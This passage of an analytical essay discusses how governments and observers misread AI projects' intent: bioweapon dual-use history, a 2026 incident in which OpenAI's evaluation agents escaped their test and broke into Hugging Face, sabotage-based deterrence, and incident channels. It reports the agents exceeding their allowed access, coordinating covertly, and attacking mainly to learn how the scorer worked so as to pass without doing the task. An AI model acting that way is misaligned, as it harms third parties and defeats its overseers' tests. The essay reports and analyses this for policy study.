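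American officials described all these projects as defensive, and each had a plausible defensive reason. A government can't easily test its vaccine against a new strain without having the strain. But the Biological Weapons Convention bans equipment designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes, and people inside and outside the government disagreed about whether the bomblet tests were legal. Some thought the peaceful purpose made them legal, while others thought the ban on weapons covered the bomblet whatever the reason for building it.

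The United States had left the projects out of the yearly declarations that members of the convention exchange to build confidence. A foreign intelligence service that discovered the projects would have found a germ factory, a bomb design and a plan for a more dangerous strain, all secret. If another country had run the same projects, American analysts would probably have suspected a weapons programme.

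Western governments had also made the opposite mistake. From the 1970s, the Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. Western governments didn't grasp the programme's scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The facilities looked civilian because many of them also did civilian work.

A worst-case test of an AI model creates a similar difficulty. OpenAI published the purpose, methods and results of its gpt-oss study, so outsiders could judge how well they fitted together. If OpenAI had kept the study secret, a competitor who learned only that it was training a model to be as dangerous as possible in biology would have had good reason for alarm.

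### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The first public account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the company's own *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. It described an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face assumed that an outside attacker was behind it and informed the police. The company didn't know which model the attacker had used, but thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the attack as an early sign of AI-led hacking, with the culprit still unidentified.

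On July 21, OpenAI (2026) published an incident notice with an explanation that Hugging Face hadn't mentioned. The intrusion was real, but it came from an evaluation of how well OpenAI's own models could hack. The models had left the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test.

Hugging Face had noticed that the attacking system seemed to be built on software for security research. Criminals can use such software too, so the clue was inconclusive. More importantly, an escaped evaluation may not have occurred to anyone as an explanation, and evidence can't make an explanation seem more likely to someone who hasn't considered it.

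OpenAI's notice mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested that the second model would be released to customers. In an update on July 28, OpenAI said that this model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. Outsiders could not check either description.

The explanation for the agents' attack also changed. In July, OpenAI thought they were after the solutions. On August 26, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. They were trying to get a passing score without doing the task as intended. On the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that the agents' actions had been misaligned with the goals of their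 assigned tasks.

METR's investigators could read the agents' messages and written reasoning, which is unusually direct evidence of motive, but their conclusion is still tentative. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it.

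The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that one or two agents were previously thought to be responsible. Hundreds of agents had coordinated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Investigators usually take coordination on this scale as a sign that somebody planned and ordered an attack, so a government investigating a similar attack could mistake a company's accident for a state operation.

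After July, observers knew that a strange attack might come from a developer's test, and disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google soon made that explanation more plausible. Observers could now make the opposite mistake and attribute every strange attack to a test. The research lab Transluce was more careful when AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. According to KTVU, it said the tactics were consistent with earlier activity it had traced to OpenAI, but it did not confidently attribute the attempt to the company.

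### Real use that passes for testing

OpenAI's own staff had an earlier chance to recognise that something was wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted them to suspicious activity by the agents on June 27, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The reason for their decision isn't public. But people who run a hacking test expect to see hacking, so an alert that would have been treated as an emergency elsewhere may have seemed less remarkable to them.

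Outsiders can similarly mistake deployment for testing when a developer calls a model a "preview" or says it is for internal use only, because both descriptions suggest that the model is still being tested. Claude Mythos Preview has few users, but a partner that uses it to find flaws in its own software is using it for real work. This is deployment in the ordinary sense of the word, even if Anthropic also learns from the results.

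An observer could tell a trial from a service by asking what the partners have to do for the developer. Testers usually have a list of questions to answer, a date when their access ends and a duty to report on the model. Customers pay for a service, apply it to their own problems and expect it to keep working. A trial preview can turn into a service without any announcement, for example if the developer renews everyone's access and stops asking for reports.

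Internal use is harder to recognise because there is no customer to ask. The lack of a release is only weak evidence that a model is just a test subject, though people may read it that way. Suppose that three months after training, 95 of every 100 test-only models are still unreleased, as are 80 of every 100 models that staff use every day. The lack of a release then favours testing over internal use by only about 1.2 to 1. Relying on it would have misled an outsider about the unreleased models that METR found were being used for Anthropic's research.

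Mistaking a working model for an experiment attracts less attention than wrongly accusing a company of preparing a product. The accused company will object and may offer evidence, but a company whose working model is taken for an experiment has no reason to correct the impression, and its statements may all be true.

### Sabotage as a response

Companies that misread each other may lose money or abandon a pause, but states have more dangerous options. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that they called mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, go as far as attacking data centres. Every state would expect this response, so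 none would make the attempt.

The threat to deter a bid for AI dominance works only if states can tell such a bid from other large AI projects. Critics, including the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, argued that they often can't. A rival may see chips and buildings but miss a better training method, or it may mistake an ordinary project for a breakthrough. Missing a real bid would make the deterrent useless, while a false alarm could start the conflict it was meant to prevent. Supporters can reply that the largest projects need enormous data centres and many employees, which makes them easier for spies to discover, but a project's purpose may still be unclear after it is discovered.

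Even a careful government could attack a training run by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that one large run in 100 is a bid for dominance, and intelligence officers find signs that are 20 times as likely in such a run as in any other. Those signs raise the odds that the run is a bid for dominance from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. If the government attacked every run with these signs, about five in six attacks would hit a run with some other purpose.

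The government might attack even if it thinks the run is probably innocent. If it thinks that ignoring a real bid would be ten times as harmful as sabotaging an innocent run, an attack seems worthwhile whenever the probability of a real bid exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. Officials could therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still attack a safety test. They might also exaggerate the harm of waiting, since much of the harm from an unnecessary attack falls on someone else, at least until the other side retaliates.

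A policy of sabotage would also create new ways to misread intent. Large training runs often fail because of faulty chips or software errors. If a government had threatened to disrupt its rival's runs, the rival would have to wonder whether each unexplained failure was an attack. Similarly, if AI agents escaped from an American evaluation and broke into a Chinese ministry, China might mistake an accident caused by poor isolation for deliberate sabotage.

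### What an incident channel could correct

On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents. Such a channel could be most useful in an event like an escaped evaluation. The American government could tell China which company's agents were responsible, what they had been doing and when the company would shut them down. Without that message, Chinese investigators might spend days assuming that a state was attacking them.

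A bare statement that the intrusion was an accident would be weak evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. Details that China could verify would count for more. If the activity stopped at the minute the Americans had promised, it would show they had found its source, but they could also stop an attack they had ordered. Logs showing that the agents had been working on a test before they escaped would be better evidence of an accident, especially if the logs matched traces on the Chinese computers. Sharing the logs would reveal something about the model and the test, so the two governments would need to agree in advance what to hand over.

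If a developer planned a very large hacking test, its government could also use the channel to announce the test before a rival's intelligence service discovered it. Daley considers a broader agreement of this kind, in which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size and let monitors check them. He thinks it plausible as long as neither country expects a small lead to give it lasting dominance. A country that did expect this would have a reason to keep its best project secret and announce only the others.

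Governments can report only what they know. OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on July 11, and the company publicly identified them ten days later. If the victim had been a foreign ministry, the American government might have spent much of that time honestly denying any involvement. When it later admitted the connection, its denials would have looked like lies. To prevent this, developers would have to monitor their evaluations closely enough to recognise an escape within hours, and they would have to tell their government before they finished investigating.
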